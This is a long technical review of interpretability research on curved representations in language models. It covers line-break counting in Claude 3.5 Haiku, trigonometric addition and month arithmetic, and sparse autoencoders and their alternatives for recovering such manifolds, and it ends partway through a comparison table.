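PCA can find a second component that resembles the slope z′(t), even though there is only one signal. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) warn in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that when genetic similarity falls with distance, maps of principal components show periodic patterns that are easy to confuse with signs of migration. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives a similar link between principal components and waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid.

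The same mathematics explains the circle of months, and it requires only that the similarity between words fall smoothly as the interval between them grows. A curve in a plot is therefore evidence that similarity falls smoothly, but not that the model uses the curve.

### Whether the curve is real

An arc in a PCA plot means that the points themselves do not lie on a straight line, so the curve is not purely a product of the plot. PCA only rotates a cloud of points and drops some of its axes, which cannot bend a straight line. If the representations of years lay on a line, the second axis would have no variance.

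But the members need not lie on a smooth curve either. Diaconis and colleagues got a similar picture when they applied PCA directly to the votes, and their model explains why. Each bill has its own coordinate in the space of votes and divides the members at one point on the political spectrum. Moving from left to right changes the vote on one bill at a time, so the path through this space makes a right-angled turn at every step. The horseshoe is a smooth projection of this jagged path, so its bend is real but reflects only the members' order on a line.

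The exponential similarity that Karkada and colleagues use has almost the same property. If the vectors for neighbouring years have length one and a dot product of q, the cosine of the angle between successive steps is −(1 − q)/2. For q = 0.98 this is −0.01, so the path turns by about 90° each year. On a smooth curve with closely spaced points, successive steps point in nearly the same direction. Modell and colleagues' theorem about distances along a curve assumes a smoother similarity function, so it does not cover this case.

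Real representations may be smoother than this formula implies, since embeddings with fewer dimensions lose the highest-frequency waves. Researchers could check this by measuring the angles between successive steps in the full space before plotting.

A curve that results from text statistics can still be useful to a model. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position in the sequence from a few of the leading waves, and that its error shrinks as it uses more of them. Finding where a curve comes from and testing whether a model uses it require different experiments.

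Researchers could test where the circle of months comes from by training small language models on text in which every month name is replaced with a randomly chosen one. This would remove the months' links to seasons and to each other, so the circle should disappear if it comes from text statistics. Removing only the sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because seasonal words can restore the circle. Researchers could then add calendar arithmetic with the correct month names to the randomized text to see whether the task can bring the circle back. Steering would be needed for evidence that a model uses the circle.

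## Whether models compute with curved structure

Even a successful intervention may not show whether a model computes with a curve. Engels and colleagues changed a model's answer by moving a day around the weekday circle, but that result is also consistent with the model representing the days as seven separate directions. To compute with the curve, a model would need one operation that moves every point the same distance along it, such as from Monday to Wednesday and from Friday to Sunday. On a circle, this operation is a rotation, which a single matrix multiplication can perform.

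### Counting characters to the end of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line breaks, a language model has to track how many characters it already contains, although the model's input is tokens with no lengths attached. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

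In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. Eight characters remain, but the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. To determine this, it needs the character count so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six principal axes to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovers the count from an early layer almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.985. The probe needs only one coordinate that rises steadily with the count, which a twisting curve can have, so its accuracy does not show that the representations lie along a straight line.

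Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. The first removed the subspace's leading axes, which seriously harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. These experiments show where the model represents the count, but it could still be reading the count as separate directions rather than using the curved structure.

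### Turning one curve against another

The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head multiplies the representation of the current token by one matrix and the representation of each earlier token by another, then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. The larger the dot product, the more information the head copies from that earlier token.

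The model stores the count at the current token and the line width at the previous line break, so a head can compare them with one dot product. The probe directions for counts and widths start with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the head that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the head's matrices raise the maximum to nearly 1 and align each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

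A two-dimensional version shows how this works. Put count i at angle ωi on a circle and width k at angle ωk, and let the head turn the counts by ωε. The dot product is then

cos(ω(i + ε − k))

and it peaks when k − i = ε, which means that ε characters remain. If ε is 5, the head responds most strongly at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. The same rotation works for every width.

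Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code could not detect the end of a line, because the product of the current position i and the line length k keeps growing and has no natural threshold. They are right about the product, but adding a constant second coordinate solves the problem. The dot product of (i, 1) and (1, −k) is i − k, which reaches zero exactly at the end of the line. So a model doesn't need a curve to compare two quantities, and any argument for the curve has to be based on its finer resolution.

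A single head is not precise enough either. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Others turn the curve by different amounts and are most sensitive in other ranges, so the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values. After finding the first such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be more, which supports the geometric account.

The computation starts with strongly curved codes. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. A linear boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

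Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, it disrupted the prediction of a line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly related to code. This supports their account of which heads do the counting, but it doesn't test whether the counting depends on a curve.

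### Why the curve ripples

Suppose a model has to distinguish 150 counts using vectors of length at most 1. The table compares three codes. For simplicity, the two curved codes join the last count to the first. The six-dimensional one combines waves that go round once, twice and three times:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
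|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three waves | 6 | 0.090 |

The rippled curve puts neighbouring counts nearly seven times as far apart as the straight line does, so the same amount of noise causes fewer errors. A straight code could match this spacing only with much longer vectors, and transformers rescale their representations, which cancels most of the advantage of longer vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts even further but would take 150 dimensions.

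The ripples make some distant counts look more alike than they should. In the three-wave code, the cosine similarity to a given point falls to −0.44 about a fifth of the way round, rises to about zero a third of the way round, and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Haiku and call it "ringing". This rebound does little harm, because the step that converts dot products into attention weights suppresses the weaker peaks.

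The mathematics that produces the circle of months can also explain the ripples, so ripples alone are not evidence that a model uses the curve. But if a curve is made of sine and cosine waves, one matrix can slide the whole curve along itself by rotating each wave's plane through its own angle, which is not possible for most twisting curves. The curve in Haiku is close to this form, since waves capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal axes.

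It is unclear how many other models turn curves in this way. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-breaking setup on open models and reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds that how much attention heads rearrange the curve varies substantially between architectures, even when probes work equally well. For bracket depth, the token embeddings are already in the right places on the curve, so the heads only read it. In one model, the heads that rearranged the curve for number size did so incoherently.

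### Adding numbers by adding angles

Circular codes suit addition because turning by one angle and then by another adds the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the representation of a number *a* is close to a weighted sum of nine terms: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This shape, which they call a generalized helix, places every number on four circles and a straight line.

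The table shows how the circles would add 27 and 58.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 58 | Sum of the angles | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | It is 85, or 185 |

The linear term can rule out 185. The circle with period 100 is not enough to fix the last digit, because neighbouring answers on it are only 3.6° apart and an error of 5° would turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, so the last digit is much less likely to be wrong.

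Adding two vectors does not add their angles. Two points at angles α and β on a circle add up to a vector that points halfway between them. To reach α + β, the network has to multiply coordinates, as in

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

An attention head that copies one number's code to another position can't do this by itself, so the feed-forward networks do it. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the codes for both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

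To test whether the helix carries the information that matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's representation in GPT-J with a nine-term approximation. They then measured how much the correct answer's score rose, so higher values in the table are better.

| Task | Full representation | Principal axes | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
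| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers far more than the polynomial and also more than the nine axes with the most variance. The polynomial also traces a curve, so this result favours periodic structure in particular. For division the polynomial does as well as the helix, which suggests that different tasks use different parts of the same code.

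The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found codes for a and b before the addition and a code for a + b after it, but could not isolate the step in between. Small networks trained on modular addition are known to use at least two different methods for that step, so finding circular codes before and after it doesn't show which method a model uses.

### Six months after August

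*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding numbers, rather than by going halfway round a circle of months. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It does the addition in layer 18 on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers and not a year of twelve months. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

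The best evidence comes from sums that differ by 12. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the representation that held the result of a month question and copied it into an unrelated addition problem. The model then gave different numbers for sums that differ by 12, and it never answered with a month. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of trials, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question produced February, and transfers in this direction gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

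The timing is also evidence against the model rotating the calendar circle to get the answer. Intervening on the last token right after layer 18 can change the answer, but probes don't reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at that token until layers 22 to 25. This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions on weekdays, because the model can read the day in the prompt from the weekday circle and still do the arithmetic on other circles.

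Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward network. These neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, argues that steering proves these circles are "real computational objects". The researchers could change the month that the model named by setting the positions on the circles to a different sum. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that later layers also get information about the answer from elsewhere. Goodfire concedes that the story is "incomplete". Yudin, in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independently reproduced the probes for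 the six periods, which confirms that the circles exist but not that the model uses them.

### A curve that the model reads along one line

Comparing numbers gives a different result. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the larger of two two-digit numbers, and it used only one direction for each despite their curve. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two codes add up to

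x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a position along its direction. A straight line in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ separates pairs in which the first number is larger from pairs in which the second is. Swapping only the part of the representation in this plane changed the model's answer about as often as swapping the entire representation at that layer, so any curvature outside the plane contributes little to this comparison.

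However, the choice of number pairs favored a linear code. The experiment used only pairs with different first digits, so that effects would be visible in the first digit of the answer. This excluded pairs such as 42 and 47, where a coarse measure of size is least reliable and the circle for last digits would be most useful.

Some neurons in layer 14 compare the two numbers only within a limited range, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into one answer. A linear code doesn't imply a linear computation, because this network represents each number along a straight direction but still needs non-linear units, each covering part of the range, to compare them.

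### How much of the behaviour each account explains

| Model and task | Measure | Result | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting | R² of the count recovered from 5 heads, and from 11 | 0.93 and 0.97 | How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, deciding to break | AUC of the flat boundary | 0.91 | Words made of several tokens |
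| GPT-J, addition | Performance with modelled instead of actual inputs to the main neurons | About 75% | The step that produces a + b |
| Llama 3.1 8B, addition | Accuracy without the 28 neurons, and with no others in that feed-forward network | 24% and 86%, against 95% normally | How later layers turn the sum into a month |

These figures can't be compared directly. An AUC of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen true line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. It doesn't measure how much of the behaviour is explained. The 75% for GPT-J is relative to a model reduced to its most important 1% of neurons, which completed only 80% of the prompts, and multiplying the two gives about 60%. Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact when they kept only the 28 neurons, so their result shows how concentrated the computation is within one layer, but doesn't show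 that 28 neurons can add on their own.

None of these numbers measures how much curvature contributes. Researchers could test this by flattening the curve, for example by moving Haiku's representation of each count to the nearest point on the best-fitting straight line, and then measuring how many line breaks the model gets wrong. If the curve lets the model distinguish nearby counts, errors should increase most when a word barely fits or barely fails to fit.

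### One curve or ten intervals

Gurnee and colleagues first found the counting circuit with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 10 million atoms. Ten of these atoms track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65, and so on, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Usually two are active at a time, and the ten together reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

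The circuit therefore has a second description, in which many linear features are each active over one interval. If the count is x = Σ fᵢdᵢ and the line width is y = Σ gⱼeⱼ, where d and e are atoms and f and g are their strengths, the head's dot product is

xᵀWy = Σ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢᵀWeⱼ)

where the matrix W combines the head's two matrices. With ten atoms on each side, the sum has 100 terms. In the geometric description, W slides one curve along the other by a fixed amount. Both descriptions give the same score, up to the error in rebuilding x and y from the atoms.

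Gurnee and colleagues regard the atoms and the curve as complementary views of one object. They found the atoms better for discovery. They had begun with only probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used the atoms to find the right quantities and tokens. But the atoms break the computation into many small parts, and the researchers call the extra effort of understanding it this way a "complexity tax". The curve is a much shorter description when the underlying quantity is known, as it is for character counts. A curve is hard to construct for concepts with no obvious scale, and the researchers relied entirely on atoms for the parts of the circuit that deal with meaning.

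Interval features can also be hard to label automatically. T-Tech found atoms with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, but automatically generated labels often missed the atoms' role in counting. A researcher who relied on the labels could have the right atoms and not recognise the circuit they form.

For addition, the features would have to be periodic, such as "ends in 7" and "ends in 8". A network could then add last digits with a 100-entry lookup table instead of a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Nikankin and colleagues that is closer to this view and describes arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons. The evidence so far doesn't rule out a lookup table, because experiments have not isolated the rotation step.

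The two descriptions differ in what they predict outside the data used to fit them. Researchers could estimate how far a head in Haiku rotates the curve using only line widths from 40 to 90, then use that single rotation to predict where the head should respond at widths from 100 to 150, allowing for the way the code compresses higher counts. A list of weights between separate interval features would give no prediction for intervals that it doesn't include.

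## Whether sparse autoencoders can recover curved structure

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten atoms together reproduced the curve of character counts, but no single atom showed that there was a curve. Low reconstruction error therefore isn't enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has recovered a curve, because the atoms may preserve the curve even if nobody can tell which of them belong to it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* with a model much like the sum of multidimensional features that Engels and colleagues used. Each representation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. For example, the representation of a text about a cold Tuesday would be the sum of a point on the loop of weekdays and a point on the curve of temperatures. The researchers claim only that the model is exact enough to prove results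 about, not that real networks follow it.

### When a few atoms are enough

Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace. For a circle, k is 2. Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures the manifold if one fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it with little error. The atoms then work as coordinate axes, and plotting their strengths against each other would show the manifold's shape.

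Their theorem has three conditions:

- Some k atoms span the manifold's subspace exactly.
- The cosine similarity between any two atoms is at most μ in absolute value, with μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The autoencoder rebuilds points on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An ideal decoder using the same atoms then captures the manifold, with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The limit on μ comes from a greedy method that repeatedly picks the atom with the largest dot product with whatever is still unexplained. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient among the k correct atoms. The atom with that coefficient has a dot product of at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other correct atoms can cancel at most μc. A wrong atom can reach at most kμc. The method is therefore sure to pick a correct atom if

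1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ

which gives μ < 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so any two atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. For the six-dimensional curve of character counts, μ must be below 1/11, or more than 84.8°. The condition applies to the whole dictionary (the full set of atoms), so one pair of similar atoms anywhere breaks it.

The theorem assumes a dictionary that already contains the right k atoms and doesn't show that training produces one. It also applies to the greedy method, not to the trained encoder, which chooses atoms in a single step.

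The greedy method also differs from a standard autoencoder in allowing negative coefficients. With non-negative coefficients, two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of their plane, so they can't rebuild a circle centred on the origin. Three atoms spaced 120° apart can, but each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, which violates the condition. Two atoms are enough only if the circle is far enough off-centre to fit between them. A fair test of capture should therefore allow more than k atoms, perhaps 2k, with one each for the positive and negative directions of each axis.

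### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder that doesn't capture a manifold can still cover it by tiling. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling, shattering and dilution. The table shows how each would represent the loop of weekdays.

| Regime | Atoms used for the loop | Change from Monday to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | The same atoms stay active and their strengths change |
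| Shattering | Many, each active on its own stretch | One atom switches off and another switches on |
| Dilution | Many, active in overlapping groups | Some atoms switch and others stay active |

The first test used artificial data. The data came from six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, giving 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each test point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. The autoencoders had 512 atoms and a fixed limit of between 3 and 25 active atoms per input.

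The smallest budgets produced shattering, and atoms were also shared among several unrelated manifolds. Intermediate budgets came closest to capture. Large budgets produced dilution, with many redundant atoms active at each point.

The best budget of active atoms is unclear. The capture score, which measures how well about k atoms reconstruct each manifold, peaked near a budget of 4. But the manifolds need 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four manifolds needs about ten active atoms, and a budget of 4 allows only one per manifold. Atoms separated most cleanly into one group per manifold at budgets of about 8 to 16, which is closer to this estimate.

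The test was also easier in one respect than a test on a language model, because its data had no superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it. They define superposition as needing more dimensions than the space has, and the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available.

### Weekdays, years and temperatures in Llama

The test on a real model used 25 autoencoders trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 million tokens of text. The five types (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) differ mainly in how they limit the number of active atoms. The main analysis used only the 16 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

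The researchers then collected representations for concepts with known values, such as ages from "They are 40 years old" and temperatures from "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". For each concept they added atoms one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The share of variance explained kept rising well past k atoms before it levelled off. No type of autoencoder represented each manifold with its own compact group of atoms, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

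The atoms for years illustrate dilution. Some responded to a decade. Others responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years rather than over one stretch of the timeline. A researcher who looked only for atoms covering neighbouring intervals would miss this second group.

How far the result generalises depends on the budgets. The autoencoders with a fixed budget could use 64, 128 or 256 atoms per token, and large budgets caused dilution in the artificial data. Smaller budgets might bring Llama's autoencoders closer to capture, but would worsen reconstruction. The comparison with k is also too strict for non-negative coefficients, although a curve that levels off well beyond 2k would still count as dilution.

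### Grouping atoms by when they are active

To find the manifold, a researcher has to discover which atoms share it. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. They reduce each atom to a switch, with sᵢ = 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For one atom, given all the others, the formula becomes

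P(sᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)))

so fitting the model amounts to predicting each atom's state from the rest. This separates direct links from indirect ones. If atoms for "umbrella" and "forecast" coincide only because both accompany an atom for weather, the model can link each of them to the weather atom and leave their own coupling near zero.

Couplings within a group should be positive for captured manifolds, negative for shattered ones, and mixed for diluted ones. The method therefore clusters atoms by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and keeps the clusters whose strengths vary mainly along a few principal axes.

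Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by cosine similarity, which can separate atoms that represent the same structure. Atoms that capture a subspace may be perpendicular to each other, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions. The clustering still found weekdays, months and years, perhaps because neighbouring atoms are similar enough to link the whole circle into one cluster.

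Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one atom is active given that another is, separated the three concepts best. Cosine similarity did not separate them. Nine atoms is a very small sample, and their selection may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the same greedy selection as before, each new atom had to explain what the earlier ones had missed, which favours atoms that point in different directions. The test also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

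The method was applied without labels to one BatchTopK autoencoder and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses to investigate. They also call the procedure a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

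Scale is another difficulty, since an autoencoder with 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on one token in a thousand are active together about once in a million tokens, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell whether two atoms exclude each other or have failed to coincide by chance.

### A rhyme described as spelling

On a tiled manifold, a language model can label each atom accurately and still miss the concept the manifold represents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the same research, gives a mild example from the temperature curve. An atom at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the label of an atom at the other end mentions extreme heat. A reader could probably guess from these two labels that the variable is temperature.

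The rhyme example in Goodfire's earlier essay is harder. An automated search found a subspace in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and "wire" is at the far end. Twenty-three atoms rebuild this structure. One is labelled "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and others refer to words that begin with "Sor", "Mor", "Dor" or "Port". Seventeen of the 23 labels mention a word or fragment containing "or". Five have no visible connection to the rhyme, including one about the sides of triangles and one about boundaries between HTML tags.

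Someone reading the list would probably conclude that the atoms concern spelling, mostly the beginnings of words, whereas rhyme depends on how words end and sound. But the essay supports the rhyme interpretation with a plot rather than an intervention, so the atoms may mainly serve other purposes and only happen to overlap with the subspace. Changing a word's position in the subspace while the model writes verse would test whether the model uses the subspace to choose rhymes.

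### Which old complaints the account explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain three known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries differ between training runs because there are many equally good ways to divide the same curve among atoms. The atoms' labels are misleading because each atom covers only part of the curve. Steering with a single atom often fails because it pushes the representation off the curve.

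They test only the first of these directly. They looked for the best overall match between the atoms of several autoencoders. The atoms' directions matched poorly across autoencoders, and their activity on random text matched only slightly better. But their activity on points from a single manifold matched well, which suggests that the autoencoders encode the same shape with different atoms.

This agreement is partly guaranteed, though, because any two autoencoders that rebuild the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The comparison also covers different types of autoencoder, whereas the complaint about instability includes runs that differ only in their random starting point. The evidence about labels consists of examples, with no measurement of how often labels on manifolds mislead.

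Peng and colleagues found that many atoms persist as autoencoders grow. Both findings could be true if atoms for ordinary directions are stable and atoms that tile curves are not. Researchers could check this by training the same autoencoder several times and comparing how often atoms reappear inside and outside the manifold groups.

### Whether larger autoencoders waste atoms on curves

A larger autoencoder may use its extra atoms to tile common curves more finely instead of to represent rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat this as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n atoms reduce a feature's loss (its reconstruction error plus the penalty for using atoms) to n^−β. The best allocation of N atoms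 minimises the sum of the features' losses, weighted by frequency.

If β is larger than α, additional tiles soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a shrinking share of atoms represents new features.

A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's atoms. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one atom. With β far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only about 3 million features. When n atoms are on the manifold, adding one more there reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β), while using it for the D-th most common feature reduces the loss by D^−1.5. For β = 0.05 and n near 100 million, the two reductions are equal when D is about 2.9 million, which explains the simulation's result.

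Whether real autoencoders are in this position depends mostly on the shape of the data. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on hollow spheres, tiling kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 atoms, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two atoms per dimension. The autoencoders had learned one atom for each end of each axis, which is the form capture takes when coefficients can't be negative. Engels and colleagues had found that the radius of GPT-2's circles varies with intensity, so this result is the best argument against the worry.

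The value of α is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the atoms of existing autoencoders for Gemma are active. This frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, and the estimate can't be right as it stands. They also estimate 0.07 to 0.34 from how language models improve with size, but call this second estimate highly speculative.

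They also looked for tiling in the Gemma autoencoders. If thousands of atoms lay along one low-dimensional curve, many would have a near-identical neighbour. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was inactive across more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against massive tiling but not against dilution, which needs only a few dozen atoms per curve at moderate angles to one another.

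The toy and Llama results therefore disagree. Variation in radius should lead to about two atoms per dimension, yet Llama's curves take more. Rippling may explain the difference, since a sparse autoencoder may do better by tiling a curve that winds through many dimensions, even if the curve's radius varies. Michaud and colleagues do not resolve that case.

### Assumptions in the encoder

The type of autoencoder also affects what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) compares types by the region of space in which each atom is active. In a ReLU autoencoder, an atom is active wherever w · x + b is above zero, which is one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU raises the threshold but keeps the boundary flat. Both types suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest.

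In a TopK autoencoder, only the atoms with the largest values stay active, so the regions depend on angle and are more flexible. But the number of active atoms is the same for every input, so a one-dimensional concept gets as many as a ten-dimensional one. The extra atoms may well be redundant, which would be one cause of dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around Llama's representations of weekdays by the most active atom. TopK sparse autoencoders divided the space by angle, while standard ones divided it with straight boundaries. Weekdays aren't a hard case for either type, since seven points on a circle are linearly separable. An onion representation is harder because it encodes position in a sequence as magnitude.

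Hindupur and colleagues designed a new type of sparse autoencoder, SpaDE, for concepts that have unequal dimensions or no flat boundary between them. They report that it finds concepts that the other types miss. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Llama, however, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance.

Bhalla and colleagues group SpaDE with methods that use landmark points as atoms, rather than directions, and rebuild each representation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. They prove that such landmarks can't tile two manifolds separately when every data point is a sum of points from both. Each landmark then represents a combination, such as a cold Tuesday. Seven weekdays and seven temperatures would need 49 landmarks but only 14 directions, because directions can be added together.

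### Regions and quadratic functions as replacements

The local factor model of Shafran and colleagues divides the representation space into regions. A region's centre usually represents a theme, and the offset from the centre refines it. In one region about genres, moving towards the centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", and moving along one of the region's internal directions promoted "detective" and "spy".

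Shafran and colleagues rated 96% of this decomposition as interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. The ratings used different standards. For the offsets, people judged whether a representation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept, whereas for the autoencoders, a language model judged whether an existing automatic label fitted the text. Poor labels could explain part of the gap, as the rhyme example suggests.

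The causal test is stronger evidence. It measures whether a method can locate the part of a representation that carries, for example, a city's continent, so that replacing this part changes the model's answer correctly. Local factor models beat sparse autoencoders on all eight combinations of model and task. On continents in Gemma, they scored 85.7 against 71.7. On a task about the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres, without the offsets, cut their score from 80 to 39.

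The model's reconstructions were worse than those of sparse autoencoders in every setting, and Bhalla and colleagues found that it explained about 55% of the variance on Llama. The largest version stores 32,000 centres with ten directions each, or 352,000 vectors. The model also fits badly where the training text had few examples. Its regions still need to be grouped, because a theme such as emotions spreads over several of them. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% with all three.

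Bilinear autoencoders change the unit itself, from a direction to a quadratic function of the representation. A simple example is

q(x) = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)²

where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions of length one. On a circle of radius R centred in their plane, q equals R² everywhere, so one unit can respond equally to all seven weekdays. No single dot product can do that without ignoring the plane altogether. A general quadratic function of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so the method restricts each function to a few directions.

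One can then read the shape from the autoencoder's weights without running any text through it. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used this method to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year and an off-centre triangle for shades of meaning of "new". In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report that bilinear autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recover the same subspace even though their individual functions differ. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders recover the same manifold but use different atoms for it.

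| Method | Basic unit | What it recovers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction | The curve, spread over many atoms | Someone has to group the atoms afterwards |
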